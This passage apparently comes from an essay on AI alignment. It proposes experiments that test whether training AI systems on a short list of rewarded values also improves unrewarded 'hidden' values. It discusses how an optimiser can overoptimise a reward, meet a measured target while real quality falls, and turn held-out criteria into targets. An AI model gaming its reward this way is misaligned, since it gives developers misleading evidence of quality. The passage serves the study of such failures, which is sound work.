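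A good result therefore holds only for the technology and the optimiser that people tested. They would have to repeat the test as AI systems became more capable, and watch for falling scores. Even a high score could be misleading, because an optimiser that usually meets each hidden criterion may still often miss at least one of them.

The hidden criteria also differ from the values people worry about. Someone was able to write them down, so they are probably easier to describe and perhaps more common in a model's training text. A language model might infer them from that text and still miss a value that nobody has put into words. If developers keep choosing whichever system does best on the hidden criteria, those criteria gradually become a target too. Developers would need to keep some other criteria that they never use to choose between systems.

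Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this test: El and Zou's training for persuasion, and Jagadeesh and colleagues' training for helpfulness alone. Neither clearly improved the qualities left off the list. Both lists were very short, however, whereas PhilosophyTutor claimed that the other values would improve too if the list contained the *main* ones.

A fairer version could use Jagadeesh and colleagues' fifteen traits. Researchers could reward seven, chosen at random, and measure the other eight, then repeat this with different choices and increasing amounts of training. If the unrewarded traits improved along with the rewarded ones at first and then declined, as real quality did in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, that would also suggest when to stop training.

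They should also record the worst result for each hidden value, as well as how often the optimiser satisfied that value, because averages can hide cases like those of the English eye patients.
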